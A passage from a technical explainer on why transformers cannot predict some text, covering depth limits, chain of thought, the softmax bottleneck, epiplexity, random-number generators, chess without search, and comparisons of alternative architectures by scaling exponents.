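Shuffling the sentences in the chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the whole chain, even though at least a third of those shuffled chains still contained the answer. When the chain was cut short, Qwen3-32B's accuracy was close to the percentage of cut chains that already stated the answer. On AIME 2024, its accuracy was 33% with half the chain, and 38% of those halves already contained the answer. By the end of a chain, the model apparently only has to find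 the sentence that contains the answer.

### What a written chain adds, and why pretraining seldom supplies one

The theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal doesn't cover a model that reads back its own output. A model that writes a chain of T tokens can run T passes in sequence. In the five-book task, it can write the current arrangement after each move, so each pass only has to apply one move to the last arrangement written.

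How much a chain of thought helps depends on its length. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer stays within TC0 if the chain's length grows only in proportion to log n. If the length can grow as a power of n, transformers with a simplified kind of attention can solve exactly the problems in P, which include solving systems of linear equations.

The content of the chain also matters. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) proved in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers remains in TC0, or in AC0 if its precision is constant, when meaningless filler tokens are added to its input. Filler gives the model more space to compute in parallel but no extra steps. Running the same layers repeatedly does add steps, and if the number of repetitions grows with log n, the model can follow five books through lists of any length.

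During ordinary pretraining, the model can't write a chain of thought, because the next input is always the author's token. It also can't pass on the results of its top layer, because each layer at the next position reads only what the layer below it produced at earlier positions. Suppose a document lists 1,000 moves and then gives only the final arrangement. To predict that arrangement, the model has to track all 1,000 moves within its fixed number of layers. If the author had written the arrangement after every move, the model would only have to apply one move for each prediction.

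People who work something out often write only the result, like the physics professor whose transcript contains the answer but not the thinking. Some documents record the working, such as step-by-step solutions in textbooks and the worked reasoning in Olmo 3's training data. Such text lets a model learn to write useful chains of thought later, but it doesn't help the model predict a bare result in somebody else's document.

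### The output layer

The last step of a forward pass could limit predictions in a different way. The output layer computes a score for each token in the vocabulary from a single vector, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. The vector typically has a few thousand numbers, but the vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens, so the model can't set all the scores independently. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck.

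For example, a vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow from the centre of a circle, with the tokens spaced around the circle. The tokens nearest to the arrow's direction score highest, and a longer arrow concentrates the probability on them. If "tea" and "coffee" are neighbours, the model can give them 70% and 30%. But it can't split the probability between two tokens on opposite sides of the circle without also giving a substantial share to the tokens in between.

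With thousands of numbers, the restriction is much looser. In *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), Godey and Artzi prove that two numbers are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, to any precision and for a vocabulary of any size. They also cite a proof that a vector much shorter than the vocabulary can represent more complicated distributions, as long as those distributions leave out the unlikely tokens.

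Godey and Artzi suspect that the bottleneck does its main harm during training. For each prediction, training computes how each of the V scores should change and passes this signal back through the output layer, which can transmit only D numbers to the layers below. In GPT-2, Llama 3, Qwen3 and two other model families, they found that 95% to 99% of the signal's size was lost.

To test whether this matters, the researchers trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters, each on 11 billion tokens. All eight had six layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, but before the output layer the vectors passed through a channel whose width ranged from 32 to 4,096 across the models. Wider channels always gave a lower loss. The model with the widest channel needed only 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth as many, to match the final loss of the model with the narrowest.

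A narrow channel restricts both the training signal and the predictions that the model can express, so the experiment can't show which restriction caused the harm. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separated the two in a model nearly 900 times smaller. Halving the number of directions in the returned signal, while leaving the predictions unrestricted, raised the loss by 0.06 nats per token. Halving the width of the output layer raised it by 0.18. Murugan also found that the part of the signal that never reaches the lower layers helps train the output layer. Removing it from the output layer's updates raised the loss of an even smaller model by 0.63.

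Murugan also questions Godey and Artzi's other main experiment. They invented a language in which every text repeats a single symbol, and found that a transformer failed to learn it when the vocabulary was large. With 131,072 symbols, they estimated that the model saw each one about 300 times. But each text repeated its symbol for 64 tokens, so Murugan calculates that the model saw each symbol in only about five separate texts. In a similar task with the same number of tokens, Murugan's own small model learned perfectly from texts of one token but got only 27% right with texts of 64. Godey and Artzi's model may therefore have failed because it saw too few independent examples.

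Researchers haven't yet established a remedy. Murugan tried several extra routes for the training signal, and none reliably beat ordinary training with a well-chosen learning rate. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) proposes a second pathway for both predictions and training signals, which would be less affected by the bottleneck. Godey and Artzi's measurements suggest that the problem becomes less severe as models get wider. If so, it contributes to the part of the excess loss that shrinks as parameters are added, not to the floor.

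### What training fails to find

A transformer may not learn a computation even when it has enough layers to perform it. One task that He and colleagues used combines the 12 even rearrangements of four books with a dial of five positions, which again gives 60 outcomes. A transformer with a fixed number of layers could get every answer right, because a fixed number of counting stages is enough. But on lists of 128 moves, networks trained without a chain were right only a quarter of the time. They had learned the part of the answer that depends on simple totals, which narrows the 60 outcomes to four, and guessed among those.

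He and colleagues attribute this to training, and they may be right. But a ceiling of 1 only means that some fixed depth is enough, and that depth could be greater than the four layers these networks have.

Another of their experiments points more clearly to training. They trained networks to write the arrangement of the five books only after every k moves, rather than after each one. Accuracy stayed at chance for every k above one that they tried. Depth can't explain this when k is small, since other four-layer networks followed about 30 moves without any chain. But those networks had received the correct arrangement after every move during training. Without that feedback, the networks that skipped steps apparently never found the method. A document that leaves out its author's working likewise gives the model no intermediate results to read and none to learn from.

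Large models can fail on lists that are far too short for depth to matter. He and colleagues described the task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. With its full reasoning, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time on four moves and 29% on eight. Without full reasoning, no model scored above 3%, even on four moves, and they did equally badly on the dial.

Parity shows why gradual training can fail. Flipping any one bit changes the answer, so a model that uses all but one of the bits still does no better than chance on random strings. The loss stays at one bit until the model uses every bit correctly. As in the game with encrypted moves described earlier, there is no series of partial improvements for training to follow.

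Writing out the running answer removes the difficulty. For the string 1011, the running parities are 1, 1, 0, 1, and each follows from the previous one and a single new bit. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites several proofs that transformers can learn parity this way. It also proves that a one-layer transformer can learn to follow permutations by gradient descent, the usual method of small corrections, if its training examples include the steps. If the conjecture about TC0 and NC1 is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this task in a single pass.

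What the model learns may still not carry over to longer problems. When the moves were like turns of a dial, Huang and colleagues' model could handle lists much longer than those in its training. With general permutations, it could handle only a fixed multiple of the training length. Many different permutations send a given object to the same place, so the lists contain more misleading matches, which spread the model's attention too thinly. To extend this limit, the researchers had the model solve somewhat longer problems, trained it on its own solutions, and repeated the process. They proved that the solvable length doubles with each round, up to a maximum that depends on the model, and experiments with permutations of five objects were consistent with this.

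Long multiplication seems to have both problems, though Yuan and colleagues are summarising other people's experiments. In one, models trained on multi-digit arithmetic failed on problems with more steps than they had practised, despite changes to the data, format and training method. In another, models made errors where digits carry over, and the researchers concluded that the models were matching new problems to similar ones they had seen. Since multiplication is in TC0, these failures concern what models learn, not what a single pass can compute.

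### How much of the loss could be at stake

Whether a depth limit matters for a particular kind of text depends first on how many steps build on one another. The formula guarantees that 32 layers can follow 64 moves, and the line fitted to trained models suggests they can follow about 1,000. A story in which a character changes rooms ten times is far too short for the theorem to apply. If a model loses track of her, the cause is more likely something it didn't learn than its depth.

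Huang and colleagues give three examples of where tracking a changing state matters in real text: following characters through a story, analysing chess moves and working out what a program will do. But much of this text is easier than the five-book task. "She went into the kitchen" makes every earlier room irrelevant, so the model only has to find the latest mention of where she is, which attention can do directly. Changes that build on one another without a reset, and whose results the author doesn't write down, are more common in code than in stories.

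A model that can't follow the books must guess among 60 arrangements, which adds 5.9 bits to its loss. In a document of 1,000 random moves followed by the final arrangement, even a perfect predictor has a loss of 5,900 bits on the moves. The model's total loss is therefore only 0.1% higher than a perfect predictor's, although it fails the task completely.

With the best-fitting floor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 71 bits of excess loss on an ordinary page of 3,000 bytes. If the model missed one answer in every hundred pages, and each miss added 5.9 bits, the misses would add 0.06 bits to the average page, less than a thousandth of that excess. For misses to make up a tenth of the excess, the model would have to average more than one per page.

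The true share could be larger than a comparison with the 71 bits suggests, because when transformers of every size miss an answer, the resulting loss counts mostly towards the fitted floor, not the excess. None of the studies discussed here measures how much of the loss on real text comes from limited depth, or how often writers leave out the intermediate steps that would make their results easy to predict.

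## Text that can only be predicted by long computation

Earlier text sometimes fully determines what comes next, but working it out takes a lot of computation. For example, if a document gives a program and its input, the program's output adds no new information, but predicting it may take a million steps. A model that can't do that much computation can only guess.

### Randomness for an observer with limited time

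Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, put this dependence into a definition. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to some data within a time limit T, and choose the one with the lowest value of

length of the program + average loss on the data

with both measured in bits. The time-bounded entropy of the data is the chosen program's loss, and the epiplexity is its length. Time-bounded entropy measures how much of the data still looks random within the time limit. Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer with that much time can find.

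For 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a program that gives heads and tails equal probability might be 100 bits long, and its loss is 1,000 bits, for a total of 1,100. A program that gives heads a 90% probability might be 120 bits long, but its loss is only 469 bits, for a total of 589. The second program has the lower total, so the time-bounded entropy is 469 bits and the epiplexity is 120 bits.

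Extra computing time doesn't help predict coin tosses, but it can help predict the output of a cryptographic random-number generator, which expands a short random seed into a long string. Suppose a 128-bit seed produces a million bits. The true entropy is only 128 bits, because the seed determines the whole string. A short program could reach that loss by running the generator on all 2^128 possible seeds, but at a billion runs per second this would take about 10^22 years. Finzi and colleagues prove that if the generator is secure, the time-bounded entropy for any efficient program (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length) is almost the full length of the string, while the epiplexity stays close to a small constant. Such a program can't distinguish the string from fair coin tosses and has almost nothing to learn from it.

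### Three cellular automata

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities by training neural networks. Their simpler estimate of epiplexity is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. A loss that falls a long way over a long time suggests that the network is learning a lot of structure. Their more rigorous method measures how many bits it would take to describe a network's training precisely enough to repeat it. Its estimates are usually several times smaller but tend to rank datasets in a similar order.

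They tested the idea on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A rule sets each cell's next value based only on its current value and those of its two neighbours, and there are 256 possible rules. The researchers gave transformers a row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. The starting row determines the final one, so the true entropy of the answer is zero under every rule.

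Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so 48 steps just shift the row by 48 places. The networks learned this quickly, and the estimates of time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, the loss never improved, so the estimated entropy was as high as possible and the epiplexity was almost zero. Under rule 54, the loss fell slowly as training continued. The estimated entropy was between those of the other two rules, and the epiplexity was the highest of the three.

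An ordinary program can compute the rule 30 output with 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, although Finzi and colleagues describe it as intractable to predict with limited computation. By their definition, the time-bounded entropy is therefore close to zero for any reasonable time limit. The experiment shows only that transformers with at most nine layers didn't learn to predict the row in the training they had. They may have had too few layers, or training may not have found the method. In another experiment, with only eight steps of rule 30, a transformer reached the lowest possible loss.

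A further experiment tested the effect of extra sequential steps. Some transformers predicted the result of 64 steps of rule 54 directly, while others wrote out the row after every four steps. Predicting directly worked better with little computation. Above a certain amount, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and their epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had learned the simple rule and were applying it repeatedly, while the others had to learn the behavior and collisions of many different moving patterns, which takes a longer description. Writing out only two, four or eight rows, including the final one, gave no advantage over predicting directly.

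A predictor can thus partly make up for too few steps by storing more knowledge. The chess networks described below do the same on a larger scale.

### The same data in a different order

For an observer with unlimited computation, the order of the data doesn't affect the total entropy, so predicting a starting row and then the final row is as hard as predicting them in the opposite order. For an observer with limited computation, one order can be much harder. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on eight steps of rule 30. The networks reached the lowest possible loss when the starting row came first, but their loss stayed above the minimum when the final row came first and they had to recover the starting row.

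The researchers then hid up to five cells of the starting row, so that the networks had to infer them. The row had 32 cells, and the data came from four steps of rule 30. With h hidden cells, the true entropy of the final row is h bits, and the networks reached that loss. But the computation they needed grew exponentially with h, as we would expect if they were trying all 2^h possible starting rows and discarding those that didn't match the cells seen so far. The program that produced the data only applied the rule and did no inference. The experiment is a small, measured example of Yudkowsky's claim that predicting a text can require work its author never did.

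They also trained models with up to 160 million parameters on chess games from Lichess, a free chess website. In one version of the data, each game's moves came before its final position, which follows directly from the moves. In the other, the final position came first, so the model had to predict the moves that led to it. The second order gave higher loss and higher epiplexity, except with little computation, where the two orders gave similar results. After further training on new tasks, models trained on the second order were about equally good at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

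### Why a limited predictor has a higher floor

A forward pass is one kind of efficient program, and efficient programs are only some of all possible predictors. Each restriction can only raise the lowest average loss that a predictor can reach:

true floor ≤ floor for efficient programs ≤ floor for one forward pass ≤ the model's loss

Every predictor with limited computation therefore has an effective floor at or above the true one. The effective floor is higher than the true floor if the text contains even a few answers that the predictor doesn't have time to work out. Time-bounded entropy differs slightly from the effective floor because it also penalises long programs, but the program's length matters little when there is enough text.

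Nobody knows how far apart these floors are on ordinary text. Finzi and colleagues estimated that epiplexity makes up only a tiny fraction of the information in web text. But their estimate of the random part includes everything their networks failed to predict, so an unrecorded coin toss and the answer to a long calculation both count as random. The floors that researchers fit with scaling laws have the same problem.

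### Hashes and products of large primes

Yudkowsky's lists of hashes and prime factors are extreme examples of text whose true floor is lower than the floor for efficient programs. Suppose a page gives the product of two 1,024-bit primes, followed by the smaller prime. The true floor for the prime is zero, but a predictor that can't factor the product has a loss of about 1,000 bits on it.

Cryptographers call a function one-way if it is easy to compute but no efficient algorithm can reverse it with more than a negligible chance of success. Finzi and colleagues' definition also covers algorithms that store a table for each length of input, provided the table isn't too large. A trained network's parameters are such a table, so no efficient network can reverse a function that is one-way in this sense, whatever the network's architecture or training. Writing out a chain of thought doesn't help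 unless the chain is impractically long.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but cryptographers have searched for decades without finding an efficient way to reverse the standard hash functions. The best published methods for factoring on ordinary computers take time that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of digits. A quantum computer could factor efficiently, but nobody has built one large enough for numbers of this size. Every other known system also fails at these tasks, so a transformer's failure at them isn't evidence of a limitation specific to transformers.

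Limits on computation explain a model's failures only in large cases. A program can factor 8,633 by trying the 21 two-digit primes, so those limits don't explain a model's failure to factor it. Likewise, if a list of hashes was made entirely from common English words, a program can hash every word in a dictionary and look for matches.

The order of the list also matters. If each text comes before its hash, the model only has to compute the hash to predict it. But common hash functions apply dozens of rounds of scrambling, each to the result of the last, and a single forward pass may not have enough layers to compute them. If a well-trained model fails on this version, that could be evidence that it has too few sequential steps.

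### Random-number generators

Simulations and games also use random-number generators, but most of these aren't cryptographic. Their output has to look random in statistical tests, but it doesn't have to resist someone trying to predict it. The Mersenne Twister, a common generator of this kind, stores a long list of numbers. It makes each new number by combining three stored ones with simple bit operations and then scrambling the result.

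Li and Zeng (2026), in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, prove that a transformer with 17 layers can carry out this procedure if it writes the intermediate steps as a chain of thought. In their construction, attention counts the numbers produced so far and fetches the earlier ones needed for the next step, and later layers combine and scramble them. Generating more numbers requires longer vectors but no more layers. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them or that a transformer could work out the generator's hidden numbers from its output.

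Li and Zeng also trained a 12-layer network on the generator's output, shortened to 8, 12 or 16 bits per number. It reached nearly perfect accuracy within about 2,000 training steps. But they used a single seed, and this accuracy was mainly on the training data. The longest sequence had 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, or about 65,000 bits, which a network with over 100 million parameters could memorise.

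In a separate prediction test, the accuracy was between 70% and 80%, which is hard to interpret. The generator's hidden state takes 19,937 bits, but the network's input in the first experiment was limited to 1,024 numbers of 8 bits each, or 8,192 bits. If the prediction test used the same network, its context generally wouldn't contain enough information to recover the state, so such high accuracy would be surprising on output from new seeds.

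Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, give better evidence that transformers can predict generators. They studied the family to which the default generator in NumPy, a widely used programming library, belongs. These generators update a hidden number s by the rule

new s = (a × s + c) mod m

where "mod m" means taking the remainder after division by m. They then scramble the bits of s and output only some of them. The researchers tested the transformers on sequences whose values of a and c had not appeared in training, so memorising the training sequences wasn't enough.

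With m = 2^16, networks trained on one type of generator were almost always right after seeing 128 numbers. On a simpler type without scrambling, networks reached 95% accuracy after about 256 numbers, even when each number showed only one bit of s. An earlier study, *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025), found that without scrambling or hidden bits, transformers could predict generators with m up to 2^32, if m was the same in training and testing.

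To predict the scrambled generators, the networks needed an amount of context that grew as half the square root of m, reaching 1,024 numbers at m = 2^22, the largest value tested. NumPy's default generator uses m = 2^128, for which the same formula gives 2^63, or about nine billion billion numbers. The formula may not hold for m that large, but the networks tested so far are far from being able to predict NumPy's generator.

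For m of 2^20 or more, the loss also barely changed when the researchers trained networks from scratch with their usual training budget. The networks learned once the researchers started them from the parameters of a network trained on a smaller m and mixed some easier sequences from that smaller m into the early training. The architecture was the same, so the original failure came from the training.

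These results don't apply to cryptographic generators. By definition, no efficient program can predict the next bit of a secure generator noticeably better than by guessing. A transformer that did so would have broken the generator, which no known program can do, so failing at this isn't a weakness specific to transformers.

### Chess without search

Chess lies between these cases. The position on the board contains nearly everything needed to choose a good move, and efficient programs play far better than people. But those programs search many possible continuations, while a forward pass has a fixed number of layers.

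In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how much of this search a transformer could replace. They had the chess engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in the positions from 10 million human games on Lichess. The 15.3 billion evaluations would have taken one processor 8,864 days. They then trained transformers to predict the evaluation of a move from the position alone. To play, the program ran the network once for each legal move, without looking at any later positions, and chose the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

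The largest network had 270 million parameters and 16 layers. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Memorisation can't explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches positions not in the training data. Against other programs on the site, its rating was only 2299. To explain the gap, the researchers suggest that people resign lost positions where programs would play on, that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings for the two groups may not be comparable.

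The network was still much weaker than Stockfish, the engine it learned from. In a tournament between programs, the network was rated 2299, while Stockfish was rated 2711 with 50 milliseconds per move and 2935 with 1.5 seconds per position. By the usual rating formula, the network would score about 9 points in 100 games against the 50-millisecond version. The network also had a little help from Stockfish, which the program used to check the network's best moves when they all seemed almost certain to win, because the network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any of them.

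Part of the gap comes from missing information. The network's input is only the current position, so it can't detect whether that position has occurred before, and a third occurrence can lead to a draw. The program checked whether its next move would cause such a draw, but it couldn't plan ahead to avoid being forced into one.

Extra computation seems to account for more. In the same tournament, Ruoss and colleagues tested the networks of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, two programs that learned by playing against themselves. Adding a search of 400 simulated continuations raised AlphaZero's rating by 478 points and Leela Chess Zero's by 440, compared with the better of each program's networks playing alone. The search uses each result to choose what to examine next, so it adds sequential steps as well as total computation.

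Among small networks with equal numbers of parameters, adding layers raised the percentage of puzzles solved from 55% with two layers to 81% with 16, but networks with 32 layers solved 80%. The deeper networks also had to be narrower, so this doesn't show that depth is unimportant beyond 16 layers. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfectly reproducing Stockfish is still out of reach, and that they can't tell whether larger networks would be enough or a different design would be needed.

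Other networks have since improved on these 2024 results. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network designed specifically for chess. Ruoss and colleagues say it outperformed their own networks of similar size with less computation, so some of the gap they found was due to their general-purpose design and training, not to the lack of search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a later 15-layer network from the Leela project. It plays at grandmaster level from a single forward pass per move, and won all five games against a human player rated above 2100.

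Chess programs that search are still the strongest. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero in April 2026. These ratings are on a different scale from the 2895, so the gap doesn't measure how far networks without search are behind. Its authors know of no language model that has reached competition level by reasoning about chess in words, so extra sequential steps alone are evidently not enough to get there.

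Playing perfect chess is much harder for a network than playing like Stockfish, which does not play perfectly itself. Finzi and colleagues note that the known way to find perfect moves requires computation that grows exponentially with the size of the board.

### How to judge a failed prediction

When a model predicts some text badly, we should ask whether a computer with unlimited time could do better with the same context. If it couldn't, the context lacks the necessary information, and only adding that information would help. If it could, but nobody knows an efficient program for the task, the model's failure isn't evidence against transformers.

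If an efficient program exists, the model may still have failed because it was too small or poorly trained. To show that it failed because it had too few sequential steps, we need evidence that more steps would help when better training doesn't. For example, the model might succeed when it can write out its working, but fail in one pass even after training with feedback on each intermediate result. The point at which it fails should also move as developers add layers, as it did in the experiments on rearranging books.

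A page of numbers could raise any of these problems, depending on where the numbers came from and what the model has already read:

| What the model is predicting | What it has already read | Why it fails | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws of a die | Earlier throws | The next throw isn't in the context | A record of the throws |
| Output of a cryptographic generator | Earlier output, but not the seed | No efficient method is known | The seed, or a way to break the generator |
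| Output of a scrambled generator with m = 2^20 | Several hundred earlier numbers | Ordinary training stalls | Training on easier generators first |
| Output of a long calculation | The program and its input | One pass may have too few sequential steps | More steps before each prediction |

The lack of sequential steps is the only reason to change the architecture. If we just want the right answer, letting the model write out its working may be enough. But to predict a result that someone else's document gives without the working, the model needs the extra steps inside the network.

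## How to tell whether another architecture predicts text better

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to the transformer, and some claim that theirs predicts text better. A lower loss isn't enough to support such a claim, because it could come from better training text, more computation or more careful tuning.

### Setting up a fair comparison

A fair comparison requires training the models on the same text and giving them the same test, with the same amount of context. For *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) prepared their training text in advance so that every model trained on the same tokens in the same order.

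Training should also take the same amount of computation for both architectures. Matching their parameter counts instead is misleading when one of them uses the same parameters several times. Schwethelm and colleagues studied looped transformers, which run some of their layers repeatedly. One with 410 million parameters predicted as well as an ordinary transformer with 580 million, but training it took as much computation as training an ordinary transformer with a billion parameters, which would have predicted better.

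Each architecture needs its own search for good training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, added a small operation to an ordinary transformer that rescales the vectors between blocks of layers and adds an early version of the input back in. With settings tuned for the changed model, its advantage over the ordinary transformer grew as the models got larger. When the changed model used the ordinary transformer's settings, the loss of an eight-layer version rose by 0.008 nats per token, and the advantage no longer grew with size. Unequal tuning can also favour a new design, if its developers tune it carefully but copy the transformer's settings from elsewhere.

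To compare models that use different tokenizers, researchers have to convert the losses to bits per byte. Each study below used one tokenizer for all its models, so its losses in nats per token can be compared with each other, but not with those from other studies.

A comparison at one size can't show what happens at larger ones. Researchers therefore train each design with several computing budgets, look for the best division between parameters and data at each budget, and fit a curve such as

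excess loss = a × C^−γ

where C is the training computation. They should then train a larger model that they didn't use in the fit, to check whether the curve predicts its loss.

### A constant saving and a steeper exponent

Suppose an ordinary transformer's curve has an exponent γ of 0.10. One rival has the same exponent but a smaller a, so it always needs a third of the transformer's computation to reach the same loss. Another rival only matches the transformer in a small test, but its exponent is 0.12. If we measure C in multiples of the computation used in that test, the transformer needs C^1.2 to reach the loss this rival reaches with C, which is C^0.2 times as much computation.

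| Rival's computation, in multiples of the small test | Saving with a smaller constant | Saving with a steeper exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | none |
| 100 | 3 times | 2.5 times |
| 10,000 | 3 times | 6.3 times |
| 1,000,000 | 3 times | 16 times |

The second rival overtakes the first at 243 times the small test.

A larger scaling exponent can reduce the computation needed for near-perfect prediction much more than a constant saving does. By the corrected version of Hoffmann's scaling law, cutting Chinchilla's excess loss to a tenth takes about 400,000 times as much computation as Chinchilla used. A constant threefold saving would reduce that to about 130,000 times. An exponent 20% larger, with no saving at Chinchilla's own scale, would reduce it to about 47,000 times.

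According to Chen and colleagues, most researchers believe that changing the architecture generally affects only the constant. It is hard to tell whether an architecture's advantage is constant or grows with computation, even for a widely used design such as mixture-of-experts, in which each token uses only some of the parameters in a layer. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which this design's advantage over ordinary transformers grows with computation, while Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat it as a constant twofold saving.

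The result also depends on the floor that researchers subtract from each design's loss. They often use the same fitted floor for every design, although it may include loss on text that only transformers fail to predict. A design that could predict some of that text would level off at a lower loss, and subtracting the shared floor would make its lower floor look like a steeper exponent.

### LSTM networks against transformers

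Before transformers, many language models were LSTM (long short-term memory) networks. An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size set of numbers called its state. It computes each new state from the previous one and the next token. A transformer can instead directly use all the earlier tokens in its context.

An LSTM carries out another step in sequence for every token it reads, so it doesn't share the transformer's limit on tracking books as they are moved along a shelf. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Olmo Hybrid* that such a network can hold the current arrangement in its state and apply the moves one by one. LSTMs still predict text worse than transformers do, which suggests that fixed depth isn't the main thing holding back prediction.

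Chen and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, which found that adding parameters reduces loss faster in transformers than in LSTMs, because transformers make better use of long contexts. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two by training computation, using transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They trained both on the C4 web pages and chose learning rates separately for each design. Assuming a floor of 1.9 nats per token, they found that loss fell toward the floor as a power of computation, with an exponent of 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as transformers to get within 3.4 nats of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5 nats. Extending the curves to computing budgets typical of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

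Later refinements to the transformer barely changed the exponent. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes developers have made since 2017, it fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. Those refinements mostly reduce the compute needed by a constant factor.

These models were tiny, and even the best of them were far from the floor. An excess of 2.5 nats is at least ten times Chinchilla's. The training texts were only 128 tokens long, which gave the transformers little chance to benefit from long contexts, so the true gap may be wider. But the training signal in the LSTMs reached back only 32 tokens, which may have kept them from learning to use all 128. Gundlach and colleagues found little published guidance on scaling LSTMs and say that better settings might narrow the gap or change the exponent.

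Small errors in the exponents also produce large errors when extrapolated. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 computing budgets, improvements since LSTMs had reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3,360, mostly through the move to transformers. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller, with the measured loss at 10^16 operations unchanged, that factor would fall to 485. If the gap were 25% larger, it would rise to 35,860. There is good evidence that transformers scale better than LSTMs, but the size of their advantage at modern scale is uncertain.

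### State-space and linear-attention models

Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so each new token takes more computation as the context grows. State-space and linear-attention models avoid this by keeping a state of fixed size, as an LSTM does, but they update it with a linear rule. Two linear updates combine into one linear update, so a computer can merge updates in pairs and process a whole training text in parallel.

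In linear attention, the state is a table of numbers. For each token, the layer writes a value into the table under a key, then reads the table with a query. Gated DeltaNet, a recent version, also weakens the older contents and partly erases any value already stored under a similar key. In Merrill and colleagues' model, one such table takes about one megabyte, however long the text is. An ordinary attention layer of similar size needs about 500 megabytes to store its keys and values for 32,000 tokens.

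The drawback is that a small table can't hold everything. Merrill and colleagues tested this with short programs that list some bits and then retrieve one of them. With 128 bits, a transformer was almost always right, but a Gated DeltaNet model was right only 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many texts repeat names, numbers and phrases from much earlier, so poor recall also raises the loss on ordinary prose. Merrill and colleagues cite a study that attributes most of the difference in loss between such models and transformers to recall.

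Two of the best-known state-space models, S4 and Mamba, update a state one token at a time but still have the transformer's depth limit. To follow the books, the update has to move numbers around within the state, and move them differently for different tokens. S4 applies the same update at every token, while Mamba only scales each number separately. Merrill and colleagues cite a proof that both fall within TC0, as transformers do. If the conjecture about TC0 and NC1 is true, neither can follow five books through arbitrarily long lists.

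Gated DeltaNet can keep track of variables as a program reassigns them if the maximum strength of its erasure is doubled. Suppose two numbers in the state are 3 and 7. For a suitable key, the strongest erasure in the original design replaces both with their average, 5, which loses the information about which was which. Doubling the strength swaps them instead, and a series of swaps can produce any arrangement. In programs that reassigned five variables 128 times, the model with this change named the right value almost every time. Without it, the model was right 22% of the time, little better than the 20% expected from guessing.

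These puzzles test what an architecture can compute rather than how well it predicts text, and the evidence on prediction is mixed. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues in which models without ordinary attention, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, scaled much like transformers. In the fits by Merrill and colleagues, a pure Gated DeltaNet model with a billion parameters needs about 20% more text than a transformer to reach the same loss. The fits also imply that a 70-billion-parameter version would need less text than a transformer, but that is about 70 times larger than any model in the study.

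### Hybrids with attention

A hybrid model combines attention layers, which can look up earlier tokens, with layers that keep a running state. Olmo Hybrid has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer and otherwise closely resembles the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

Assuming the same conjecture, Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid can solve some problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone. In one such problem, a program repeatedly swaps some variables and then uses one of them to pick a bit from a long list. Small trained hybrids stayed essentially perfect as the lists grew, while the pure models got worse.

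To see whether hybrids also predict text better, the researchers trained each design at seven sizes, from 60 million to a billion parameters, with five amounts of text per size. They tested the models on 11 collections of new text and fitted Hoffmann's formula to the losses. When they gave all the designs the same exponents, 0.22 for both parameters and data, the constant B in the data term was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. Because the exponent is small, this modest difference is worth a lot of text:

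(94.9 ÷ 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

The transformer would therefore need about 1.8 times as many tokens to make its data term equally small. When the researchers fitted the exponents freely, they couldn't tell the two designs' exponents apart, so the results support a constant-factor saving in tokens rather than a steeper exponent.

Even the constant saving is uncertain at larger scales. For 10^22 operations, the fits predict a loss of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.14 nats in favour of the hybrid to 0.06 nats in favour of the transformer. The designs also shared optimizer settings rather than using separate ones, which could have biased the comparison either way. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025), a scaling study of transformers and Mamba-based models with up to 3 billion parameters, likewise lists one learning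 rate for each model size.

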